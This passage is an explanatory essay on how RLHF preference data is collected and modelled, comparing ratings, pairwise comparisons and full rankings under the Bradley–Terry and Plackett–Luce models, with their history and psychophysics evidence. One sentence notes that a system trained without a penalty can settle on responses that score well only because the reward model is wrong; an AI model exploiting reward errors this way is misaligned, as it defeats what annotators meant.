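# Pairwise Comparisons, Full Rankings and the Bradley–Terry Model in Learning from Human Preferences

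## Comparisons, ratings, rankings and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read responses to a prompt and indicate which they think are better. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the AI system to produce responses that score well.

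Developers usually ask annotators for pairwise comparisons, in which the annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. They usually turn the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on the playing strengths of competitors in a tournament. Developers could ask a different question or fit a different formula. Their reasons for preferring this combination matter most when the responses are close in quality, because human judgement is least steady then.

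### Four ways to ask

Suppose that someone asks an AI system why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the system produces four responses.

- A: "Cold speeds up staling. The starch in bread slowly recrystallises after baking, and it does so fastest a little above freezing."
- B: "Bread stales because its starch recrystallises, and fridge temperatures speed that up. Keep it at room temperature, or freeze it."
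- C: "The fridge is close to the worst temperature for bread, because starch firms up quickest there. The freezer almost stops the process."
- D: "Starch molecules line up into crystals as bread ages, which makes it hard. Refrigeration makes this happen faster."

All four are correct and of similar length. B gives some practical advice, C hints at it, and A and D stick to the explanation.

A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5. The annotator reads each response by itself and may well give all four a 4, in which case the developer learns that all four are decent but not which is best. Ratings also depend on the annotator's sense of what a 4 is, which can drift over a day's work. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) lists this calibration problem among the known weaknesses of rating scales.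 However, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and four responses need only four ratings.

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses side by side and picks one. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n responses, so comparing every pair takes six questions for four responses and 45 for ten. The interface may allow a tie, and it may also ask how strong the preference is. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the annotator to favor one response.

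In best-of-K choice, the annotator picks only the best of K responses, which is quicker than comparing them in pairs or ranking them all when there are several. If an annotator picks B from A, B, C and D, we learn that B beat the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. Ou and colleagues treat this format as a special case of ranking in which the annotator leaves the rest of the order unspecified. Users of image generators make this kind of choice when they pick one picture from a set.

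For a full ranking, the annotator puts all four items in order, perhaps B, C, A, D. That is one of 24 possible orders, and it settles all six pairs at once. The six results are always consistent, so if B is above C and C is above A, then B is above A. Six separate comparisons may be inconsistent, since only 24 of the 64 ways to answer them without ties correspond to an order. But unless the interface permits ties, an annotator who cannot tell A from D must still rank one above the other, and the finished ranking does not show that the annotator was unsure.

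| Format | What the annotator does with A, B, C and D | Pairs settled, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each one separately | Only those with unequal scores |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | One per question |
| Best-of-K choice | Picks the best of the four | Three |
| Full ranking | Orders all four | Six |

### From judgements to a trained system

Lambert's RLHF Book presents the standard procedure in three steps.

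1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of questions and answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.
2. They sample responses to many prompts, collect annotators' judgements of them, and train the reward model. This is usually a copy of the model from step 1 with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.
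3. The system writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty in step 3 for moving too far from the model they started with. Without it, the system can settle on a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Annotators take no part in step 3. What they meant reaches the AI system only through the scores, so a mistake in the question or the formula carries through to the finished system.

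RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on worked examples, as in step 1, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, human preferences are now used largely for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The bread responses are a fair example. Lambert reproduces a similar case from real use, in which test versions of ChatGPT gave two answers, shown side by side, that were so close in content that a choice between them is bound to be noisy.

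### The formula and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model starts from the assumption that each response has a score, which for response A is written r_A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. In an older, equivalent form, each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. For example, a team of strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating a team of strength 1. A competitor's score r is the logarithm of its strength.

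The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Zhao points out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 7 therefore does not mean that a response is good, and comparisons within prompts do not by themselves show whether a 7 on one prompt is better than a 5 on another.

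To train the reward model, developers look for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. For one comparison it is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which makes it one of the most familiar calculations in statistics. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, puts the AI system's own probabilities into the same formula.

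Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.0, C a score of 0.8, and A and D 0.5 each. A fifth response, which wrongly blames cold air for killing the yeast, scores −1.0. The gap is 0 between A and D, 0.2 between B and C, 0.5 between B and A, and 2 between B and the fifth response.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the higher-scoring response | Loss after that pick | Loss after the opposite pick |
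|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each comparison pushes on the gap between two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model had given to the annotator's choice, so more surprising choices push harder. The push is 0.12 if an annotator prefers B to the wrong response and 0.88 if the annotator prefers the wrong response. Between B and C, either choice pushes by about 0.5, in opposite directions. The scores stop changing only when many such pushes balance.

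### What makes a preference subtle

A preference is subtle when its reward gap is small compared with the noise in the annotator's judgement. The Bradley–Terry formula implies a specific level of noise. Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent model in which the annotator sees each response's score with a random error added and picks the response whose score seems higher. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.5 are subtle because they are only a ninth and a little over a quarter of that. A gap of 2 is larger than the standard deviation and so is not subtle, though there is no sharp boundary.

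At a gap of 0.2, an annotator who follows the formula picks the lower-scoring response 45% of the time. It would take nearly 400 independent judgements of that pair for an ordinary 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split, and about 60 at a gap of 0.5. Datasets can have far fewer judgements per pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses 13,952 comparisons of written arguments, with one annotator per pair. The formula can still be fitted to such data because it pools evidence across pairs, so every comparison that involves B helps to estimate B's score.

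Comparisons between items of similar quality are useful, at least if annotators behave as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that the information a comparison gives about the scores is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of one outcome. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.105 for a pair whose scores differ by 2. The even pair therefore gives more than twice as much information, although each individual answer is much less predictable. Zhao cautions that pairs which are too similar may produce noisy and expensive labels. Tired annotators who click at random on hard pairs will also produce splits near 50%, and those splits contain no information about quality.

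### Question, data and formula

A developer can decide separately what to ask the annotator, in what form to store the answers, and which formula to fit, though discussions of this subject often conflate the three decisions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The developers then split the rankings into pairs and fitted a model using the Bradley–Terry loss.

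Splitting a ranking into pairs is called rank breaking. The ranking B, C, A, D becomes six rows of data: B over C, B over A, B over D, C over A, C over D, and A over D. Someone who opened the file later would see only pairs and could easily conclude that the annotator had compared pairs.

Developers who ask for graded comparisons commonly discard the grades and keep only which response won. Developers can also collect ratings and pair a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one. Or they can keep a ranking whole and fit the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the remaining responses.

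In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert uses "rankings" for any relative judgement, as opposed to ratings. He adds that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, though he calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". A project said to have "trained on rankings" may therefore have collected only comparisons between two responses.

### Two claims to test

The common explanation is that people judge pairs more reliably than they rank, especially when the differences are subtle (the reliability claim), and that this is why the Bradley–Terry model became the standard formula (the origin claim).

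Ocampo and colleagues come close to claiming that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than full rankings when they write that comparing two arguments at a time reduces mental effort and annotation time "instead of ranking a whole set". Many papers that appear to endorse this claim are instead comparing pairs with ratings. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes pairwise data as often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute numerical scores, and Zhao makes the same comparison. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes pairwise comparisons as more sensitive to subtle differences than scores for single items. These advantages over ratings don't show that pairs are better than rankings, since a ranking is also a relative judgement.

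Pairs may not have a clear advantage over rankings. After a study with 360 people, Ou and colleagues recommended interfaces that show a list. A single comparison is surely less work than ordering five responses, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that ordering five is faster than judging all ten of their pairs separately. A fair test would use the same responses for both methods, compare annotators' direct judgments of pairs with the judgments implied by rankings, and separately examine pairs of responses close in quality.

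The origin claim also needs historical evidence. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the formula the default objective for reward models trained on pairs. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the popularity of pairs by their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice, and does not mention difficulty in ranking. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, considered it unclear why a model built for contests between players should work for reward modeling, since most responses are compared with very few others. Even if the reliability claim is true, the origin claim could be false, because a developer whose annotators rank without trouble can still break the rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry.

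## The mathematics of pairs and full rankings

Finding out how well people rank takes experiments, but if annotators behave as the formulas describe, mathematics alone can establish how much a pair or a ranking reveals about the scores, and what a developer loses by splitting a ranking into pairs. The history of the formulas also bears on the origin claim, since they are decades older than RLHF and were developed to solve other problems.

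### Five problems behind the formulas

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) builds a scale from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone proposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates, and that the observer picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment. When two specimens are close, the better one wins only a small majority of the comparisons, and the size of the majority indicates the distance between them. If the better one wins every time, the comparisons show only that the distance is above some minimum. The method therefore needs specimens that differ slightly, and Thurstone noted that psychological scales rest on differences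 that observers can barely perceive, or cannot consciously perceive at all.

His general law is

S_1 − S_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2)

where S_1 and S_2 are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of their impressions, ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x_12 is the proportion of wins converted into a point on the normal curve. A specimen that wins 69% of the time has an x_12 of 0.5. In the simplest version, called Case V, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, so a 69% majority means a distance of 0.5 × 1.41, or 0.71 standard deviations. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling".

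The correlation term explains one advantage of relative judgements. A generous mood raises an observer's impression of both specimens, so it cancels out of the comparison. It also cancels out of a full ranking if it lasts throughout the task, but not out of two ratings given on different days.

Ernst Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation 2001) is about rating chess players. Zermelo grants that counting wins works well when every player meets every other equally often, but it fails when a tournament breaks off early and the players have played different numbers of games. He therefore applied what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula and looked for the playing strengths that made the actual results most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out that Zermelo simply asserted this formula. (Glickman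 dates the paper to 1928, though others give 1929.) The data came in pairs because chess is a game for two. No judge was involved, so the pairs were not a way to make ranking easier.

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the formula in their 1952 paper, *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs: I. The Method of Paired Comparisons*. In experimental design, a block is a set of measurements made under the same conditions, such as one taster's session. A complete block contains every product in the experiment. An incomplete block contains only some of them, which helps if there are twelve products and a taster's palate tires after three. The experimenter spreads the products over many small blocks, so that each is compared with several others, and then needs a way to combine the results.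 A pair is the smallest useful block, and a pairwise comparison is a ranking of two items.

*Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry advised experimenters to compare "experimental treatments" by the logarithms of their fitted strengths. Reward models now output these logarithms as scores. Of the five problems, Bradley and Terry's comes closest to the reliability claim, because a standard reason for using small blocks is that one judge can take in only so much. But a block of three or four products out of twelve is also incomplete, so this reason does not favor pairs in particular.

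In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom relating people's choices from different menus. As Hamilton and colleagues present it, the probability of choosing an item from a smaller selection equals its probability on the full menu divided by the combined full-menu probability of everything in the selection. Suppose annotators choosing among the four bread responses pick B 40% of the time, C 30%, A 20% and D 10%. If they see only B and C, they should pick B with probability 40/(40 + 30), or 57%. The odds of B over C are four to three with or without A and D, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Choice probabilities obey the axiom only if each item has a fixed strength and is chosen with probability proportional to that strength, which on a menu of two is the Bradley–Terry model.

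Robin Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) dealt with complete orders, such as the finishing order of a horse race. The ranking model is now named after both Plackett and Luce because each of its successive choices follows Luce's rule.

### From a noisy impression to Bradley–Terry

Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the fluctuations follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail. The derivation has four steps.

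1. Response A has a true score r_A, and the annotator perceives r_A plus a random error. The same goes for B, with a separate error. The annotator picks the response with the higher perceived value.
2. A standard Gumbel error is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Write a for exp(r_A) and b for exp(r_B). A's perceived value is then below x with probability exp(−a·exp(−x)), and B's with probability exp(−b·exp(−x)).
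3. Replace each perceived value v by t = exp(−v). High values become small ones, so the annotator now picks the response with the smaller t. A's t exceeds any number s with probability exp(−as), which is the distribution of a waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate a. B's t is a waiting time with rate b.
4. The chance that A's time falls at s while B's is still to come is a·exp(−as) × exp(−bs). Adding this up over all s from zero to infinity gives a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

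With Thurstone's normal noise, the last step gives an area under a normal curve instead of a simple fraction. In 1927, finding that area meant looking it up in a table. The two models give nearly the same probabilities. The table below compares them after stretching the normal curve to match the logistic one as closely as possible.

| Reward gap | Higher-scoring response wins, Gumbel noise | Higher-scoring response wins, normal noise |
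|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% |

Subtle preferences are not a reason to choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone, because the two models' predicted probabilities for such preferences differ by less than one percentage point. The difference matters only for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 6, an upset is about twelve times as likely under Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

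Each kind of noise has a psychological argument behind it. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh that treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the annotator averages the stimuli, the impression is approximately normal. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, it follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. On this reading, people who judge a response by its most striking feature fit the Bradley–Terry model more closely, and people who weigh everything fit Thurstone's more closely. However, other noise distributions, including the exponential, also lead to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a good fit to comparison data does not show that the noise was Gumbel.

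Many derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula use no psychology. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen routes to it. One starts by requiring that, given who played whom, the competitors' win totals contain all the information in the data about their strengths. Another shows that, under a few sensible conditions, any formula for the winning probability needs at least two arithmetic operations, and a/(a + b) uses exactly two. Glickman adds that when everyone has met everyone else equally often, ranking competitors by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins. These are good reasons for a statistician to like the formula, and none of them depends on whether people can rank.

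### What the data leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the data cannot fix the zero point. Zermelo made the strengths in his worked example add up to 100, and the modern convention is to make the scores add up to zero. Fang and colleagues explain that one such rule is enough only if the comparisons link all the items together. If annotators never compare answers about bread with poems, each group has its own zero point to fix. A reward model places both groups on one scale only because it uses the same network for every prompt.

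The size of the noise sets the unit of the scale, so the unit is not arbitrary. Doubling every score would widen a gap of 0.5 to 1 and raise the predicted majority from 62% to 73%.

Unanimous judgements cause a different difficulty, because they make the fitted gap grow without bound. If A wins w out of n comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is log(w/(n − w)). Nine wins out of ten give a gap of 2.2, and 99 out of 100 give 4.6. With ten out of ten, the average loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so a larger gap always fits slightly better. Ten unanimous votes are strong evidence that A is better, but they set no upper limit on how much better.

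The same thing can happen in a larger tournament, even if no single item wins every time. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that a unique, finite solution requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Glickman notes that Zermelo had already handled tournaments that fail this condition by breaking them into parts that meet it. A preference dataset with one judgement per pair, and no response in more than one pair, fails Ford's condition in every pair. A dataset with one ranking per prompt also fails it, because the fit keeps improving as the scores in each ranking move apart. A penalty on large scores restores a finite answer, as does a Bayesian prior, which is an initial assumption about how widely the scores spread.

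### The probability of a full ranking

The derivation of Bradley–Terry extends easily to rankings. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have scores whose exponentials are w, x, y and z. Each response has a waiting time, as in step 3, and the annotator's ranking is the order in which these times end.

The chance that W comes first is w/(w + x + y + z), by the same calculation as before with four terms in place of two. Waiting times of this kind have no memory: however long an event has failed to happen, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. Once W is out of the way, the other three are therefore in the same position as if the contest had just begun. The chance that X comes next is x/(x + y + z), and the chance that Y then beats Z is y/(y + z). Multiplying the three gives the Plackett–Luce probability

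P(W, X, Y, Z) = w/(w + x + y + z) × x/(x + y + z) × y/(y + z)

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) presents Plackett–Luce as the model in which an annotator perceives a value for each response once, with Gumbel noise, and sorts the responses by those values. This produces the same ranking probabilities as repeatedly picking the best remaining response, so the model does not require annotators to work from the top down.

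Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Two responses therefore appear in the right order just as often in a ranking of nine as in a direct comparison. The model doesn't account for the tiredness or confusion that might make long rankings worse, so anyone who uses it to show that rankings are efficient has already assumed that the reliability claim is false.

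### How much a ranking reveals

Suppose that W, X, Y and Z have scores of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 9.85. The probability that an annotator ranks all four correctly is

4.48/9.85 × 2.72/5.37 × 1.65/2.65 = 0.455 × 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.14

The annotator has a 14% chance of ranking all four items correctly, compared with 4% (one in 24) for a random order. The 14% is lower than the 62% chance of ordering W and X correctly when comparing only those two, because a full ranking is correct only if all six of its pairs are. Most incorrect rankings get only some of the pairs wrong, and on average 4.1 of the six pairs in a ranking are correct. If the annotator judged the six pairs separately, the average would be the same, but the chance of getting all six right would be lower, at 11%.

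The number of possible answers gives a rough idea of how much information a judgement can convey. One comparison has two possible outcomes, or one bit. A ranking of four responses has 24 possible orders, or about 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons have 64 possible sets of answers, or six bits. The ranking conveys less because some of its pairwise results follow from the others.

Pairs from one ranking therefore never contain a cycle, in which W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W. With these four scores, an annotator who compares each pair separately and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly still produces at least one cycle in about half of all sets of six comparisons. The absence of cycles in pairs taken from a ranking does not show whether the annotator is consistent.

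Bits measure the variety of possible answers, so even an annotator who orders four responses at random produces 4.6 bits. A better measure is how precisely a judgement lets us estimate the scores. For one comparison, this depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. By this measure, choosing the best of m equally good responses is worth 2(1 − 1/m) comparisons. Choosing the best of four is therefore worth 1.5 comparisons, the best of the remaining three 1.33, and the better of the last two 1, so a full ranking of four is worth about 3.8.

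| Judgement of four equally good responses | Possible answers | Bits at most | Pairs settled | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-four choice | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 |
| All six comparisons, made separately | 64 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

As rankings get longer, the gap widens between the number of pairs they contain and the number of independent comparisons they are worth. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but is worth only about 12.3 independent comparisons.

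These figures let us quantify the reliability claim. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so if ranking four responses doubled the noise in an annotator's impressions, the ranking would be worth 3.8/4, or slightly less than one careful comparison. If an annotator can rank four close responses in the time it takes to make two comparisons, ranking is more informative unless it raises the noise by more than about 38%. If ranking takes as long as four comparisons, separate comparisons are slightly better even with no extra noise. The case for pairs therefore depends on how many more errors rankings contain and how long they take, not just on whether they contain more errors.

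### Which pairs to keep

A developer who wants to fit the simpler Bradley–Terry model to rankings must decide which pairs to extract from them. Given enough rankings, only some choices recover the right scores.

Suppose that response F has strength 3 and responses G and H each have strength 1. F should then beat G three times as often as it loses to G. Under Plackett–Luce, annotators produce the rankings FGH and FHG 30% of the time each, GFH and HFG 15% each, and GHF and HGF 5% each. The table shows the comparisons between F and G that would result from four ways of splitting these rankings.

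| Pairs that the developer keeps | F over G, share of rankings | G over F, share of rankings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| The top response against each of the others | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 45% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Each of the others against the bottom response | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |

Keeping only neighbours biases the estimate, even though the remaining pair follows from the other two. The developer discards the comparison of F and G whenever H comes between them, and this happens six times as often in the order FHG as in GHF. The developer therefore loses the clearest wins for F and wrongly concludes that F's strength is 2.25. More rankings would make the developer more certain of this number without correcting it.

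In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed that a way of splitting rankings into pairs is consistent if and only if each pair it keeps has the right ratio of wins to losses. Consistent means that the estimates approach the true scores as the data grow. They proved that keeping all pairs is consistent, as is keeping every pair that involves one of the top k responses, or every pair within the bottom k. Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking is consistent only when all the scores are equal. InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs, so by this result their method was consistent.

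The last row of the table shows an error that incomplete rankings can cause. If annotators mark only the worst of three responses, the developer can extract two pairs, one for each response that beat it. Those pairs make F look 4.5 times as strong as G. Marking only the best response causes no such problem, because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top and does not work the same way in reverse. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes extracting every pair that a partial ranking implies, and weighting them all equally, as common practice. The paper warns that this can leave an error that remains even with unlimited data.

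Which choices of pairs give consistent estimates depends on the noise model. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) extended the analysis to a wider family of models, including those with normal noise, and gave a condition under which keeping all pairs is the only consistent choice. This gives a developer who is unsure about the noise another reason to keep all the pairs.

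Splitting rankings into pairs can also reduce computation. The standard method for fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings repeats a calculation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of items. Azari Soufiani and colleagues instead count pairs once and solve a single set of equations. In simulations with ten items and up to 1,000 rankings, their all-pairs method ran much faster than the standard one and estimated the strengths about as accurately, while the neighbours-only method did worse than both.

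### Fitting rankings whole or as pairs

Even when every pair from a ranking is included, the Bradley–Terry loss treats the pairs as independent evidence, although they are not. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this approach with fitting the Plackett–Luce probability of each whole ranking. It assumes that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, but the whole-ranking fit has a smaller error once there are enough data.

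Zhu and colleagues checked the result on simulated rankings of four and nine responses, with 10 to 500 rankings per dataset. Whole rankings gave the smaller error as the datasets grew, and the advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. Their bounds for limited data seem to favour splitting rankings into pairs, because the bound for whole rankings worsens steeply with the length of the ranking. They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a real weakness.

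When each response has its own score and all the scores are equal, the variance formulas from Zhu and colleagues imply that a developer who splits rankings of four into pairs needs about 6% more rankings to match the precision of using the full rankings. With rankings of nine, the developer needs about 14% more. This is a small increase in exchange for using a standard loss function, and it is far smaller than the difference between collecting a ranking and collecting a single comparison. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), however, describes the loss of accuracy from splitting into pairs as significant, though it deals with a more general problem in which annotators may leave parts of the order unspecified.

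Treating the pairs as independent does more damage to estimates of uncertainty. The usual calculation counts the six pairs from a ranking of four as six separate judgements, which makes the standard error about 23% too small. For rankings of nine, it is about 45% too small. Zermelo's treatment of draws has a similar flaw. He counted every win twice and every draw as one win and one loss, and Glickman observes that this doubles the apparent number of games and makes the estimates look more certain than they are. A developer who pools pairs from rankings of different lengths will also overweight the long ones, because a ranking of nine contributes six times as many pairs as a ranking of four but only about three times as much information.

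### Efficiency if the model holds

All these results assume that annotators follow the model, and one real dataset suggests that this assumption can matter a lot. Azari Soufiani and colleagues repeated their simulation with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. This time the all-pairs method did clearly worse than the whole-ranking fit, and the neighbours-only method did not converge. They believe this was mainly because Plackett–Luce does not fit the sushi rankings well. They had no independent record of the true preferences, so they measured accuracy against the whole-ranking fit to all 5,000 rankings, which favoured that method. When the model is wrong, two methods that should agree can give different answers, and the mathematics does not show which is closer to what people like.

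The theory accounts for human limits only by assuming that rankings are short. Zhu and colleagues cite psychologists for the claim that people can compare only a small number of items, and restrict their analysis accordingly. Within that limit, their simulated annotators are exactly as accurate in a ranking of nine as in a pair. Thurstone was more cautious about his own model. He defined his scale so that one observer's impressions would be normally distributed, but he treated normality across a whole group as a further assumption, safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way". He also proposed testing whether normal noise gives more consistent scales than noise of other shapes. The choice between pairs and rankings depends most on how much noisier an impression becomes when the annotator has several close responses to keep in mind, and Plackett–Luce assumes that it becomes no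 noisier.

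## Laboratory studies of judging small differences

Psychologists have measured the noise in human comparisons since the nineteenth century, mostly using weights, tones and lights because the experimenter knows their true order. The results show clearly how errors increase as two items become more alike. They provide less evidence about full rankings, because most of the classic experiments asked people either to compare two items or to name a single item.

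### Telling two close items apart

In the method of constant stimuli, an experimenter fixes a set of intensities in advance and presents each many times in an unpredictable order. CUNY's *Psychophysical Methods* gives the example of an observer who reports whether a light is visible. The observer always sees it at 36 units and never at 1 unit, and the share of sightings rises along an S-shaped curve between those intensities. The threshold is the intensity that the observer sees half the time, here 17.5 units.

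The same method works for discrimination. The experimenter gives an observer a standard weight of, say, 200 g and a slightly heavier one, and asks which is heavier. Psychologists often define the just noticeable difference as the one that people judge correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and always being right. If this difference is 4 g for some observer, and the observer's impressions fluctuate as Thurstone assumed, we can calculate how often the observer will judge any other difference correctly.

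| Difference from 200 g | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| 1 g | 57% |
| 2 g | 63% |
| 4 g | 75% |
| 8 g | 91% |

Errors rise because the fluctuations stay the same size while the difference shrinks. The observer's ability to tell the weights apart declines gradually, with no abrupt cutoff. Even with a difference of 1 g, the choices carry a little information, although they may feel like pure guesses to the observer.

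For many physical qualities, the just noticeable difference is roughly a constant fraction of the standard, which is known as Weber's law. An observer who needs a difference of 4 g to tell weights apart at 200 g needs about 8 g at 400 g. The quality of a written answer has no physical unit, so Weber's law has no obvious counterpart for it. The S-shaped curve still applies, at least in outline, but it gives no reason to prefer pairs to rankings, because someone who ranks close items also has to tell them apart.

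### Naming items one at a time

People do much worse when they have to identify an item by itself. In an absolute identification task, the experimenter numbers a set of tones from low to high, plays one, and asks for its number. Miller (1956) reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Listeners never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, often confused five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to naming six tones perfectly. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness (about five levels), 1.9 for the saltiness of water (about four) and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line (nine or ten). The average over all the qualities Miller listed was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven levels.

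The limit on how many tones people can identify does not come from their hearing. Miller reports that changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 barely changed the limit. Listeners who can name five high tones and, separately, five low ones still fail to name them when the experimenter combines all ten into one series. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people told the fifth and sixth items of a series apart almost perfectly when only those two were used, but much less well when they were part of a larger set.

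Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no lasting record of what a "number 5" sounds like. Instead, the listener estimates the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and adds it to the number the experimenter gave for the previous tone. If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems two steps higher, the answer is 6. The model accounts for a bias in answers, found throughout these experiments, towards the previous item and slightly away from earlier ones. It also fits the finding that people confuse neighbouring loudness levels less when successive tones are close together.

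Some researchers dispute this explanation. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected that people become more accurate after a large jump between tones, which the model could reproduce only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the model. Both sides accept that people name single items poorly, but they disagree about why this limit exists.

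This is good evidence against ratings, because an annotator who scores responses one at a time from 1 to 7 is doing something close to absolute identification, and may well drift towards the previous score. It is not evidence against rankings, which need no memory of a scale. Miller's seven is the number of levels people can name, though it is sometimes mistaken for the number of things they can rank. Miller also discussed the roughly seven digits that people can repeat after one hearing, and suspected that the match was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

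### What could make a full ranking harder

Memory is the most obvious difficulty. An annotator comparing two responses has to remember the merits of one while reading the other. Ranking four requires remembering impressions of all four or rereading them.

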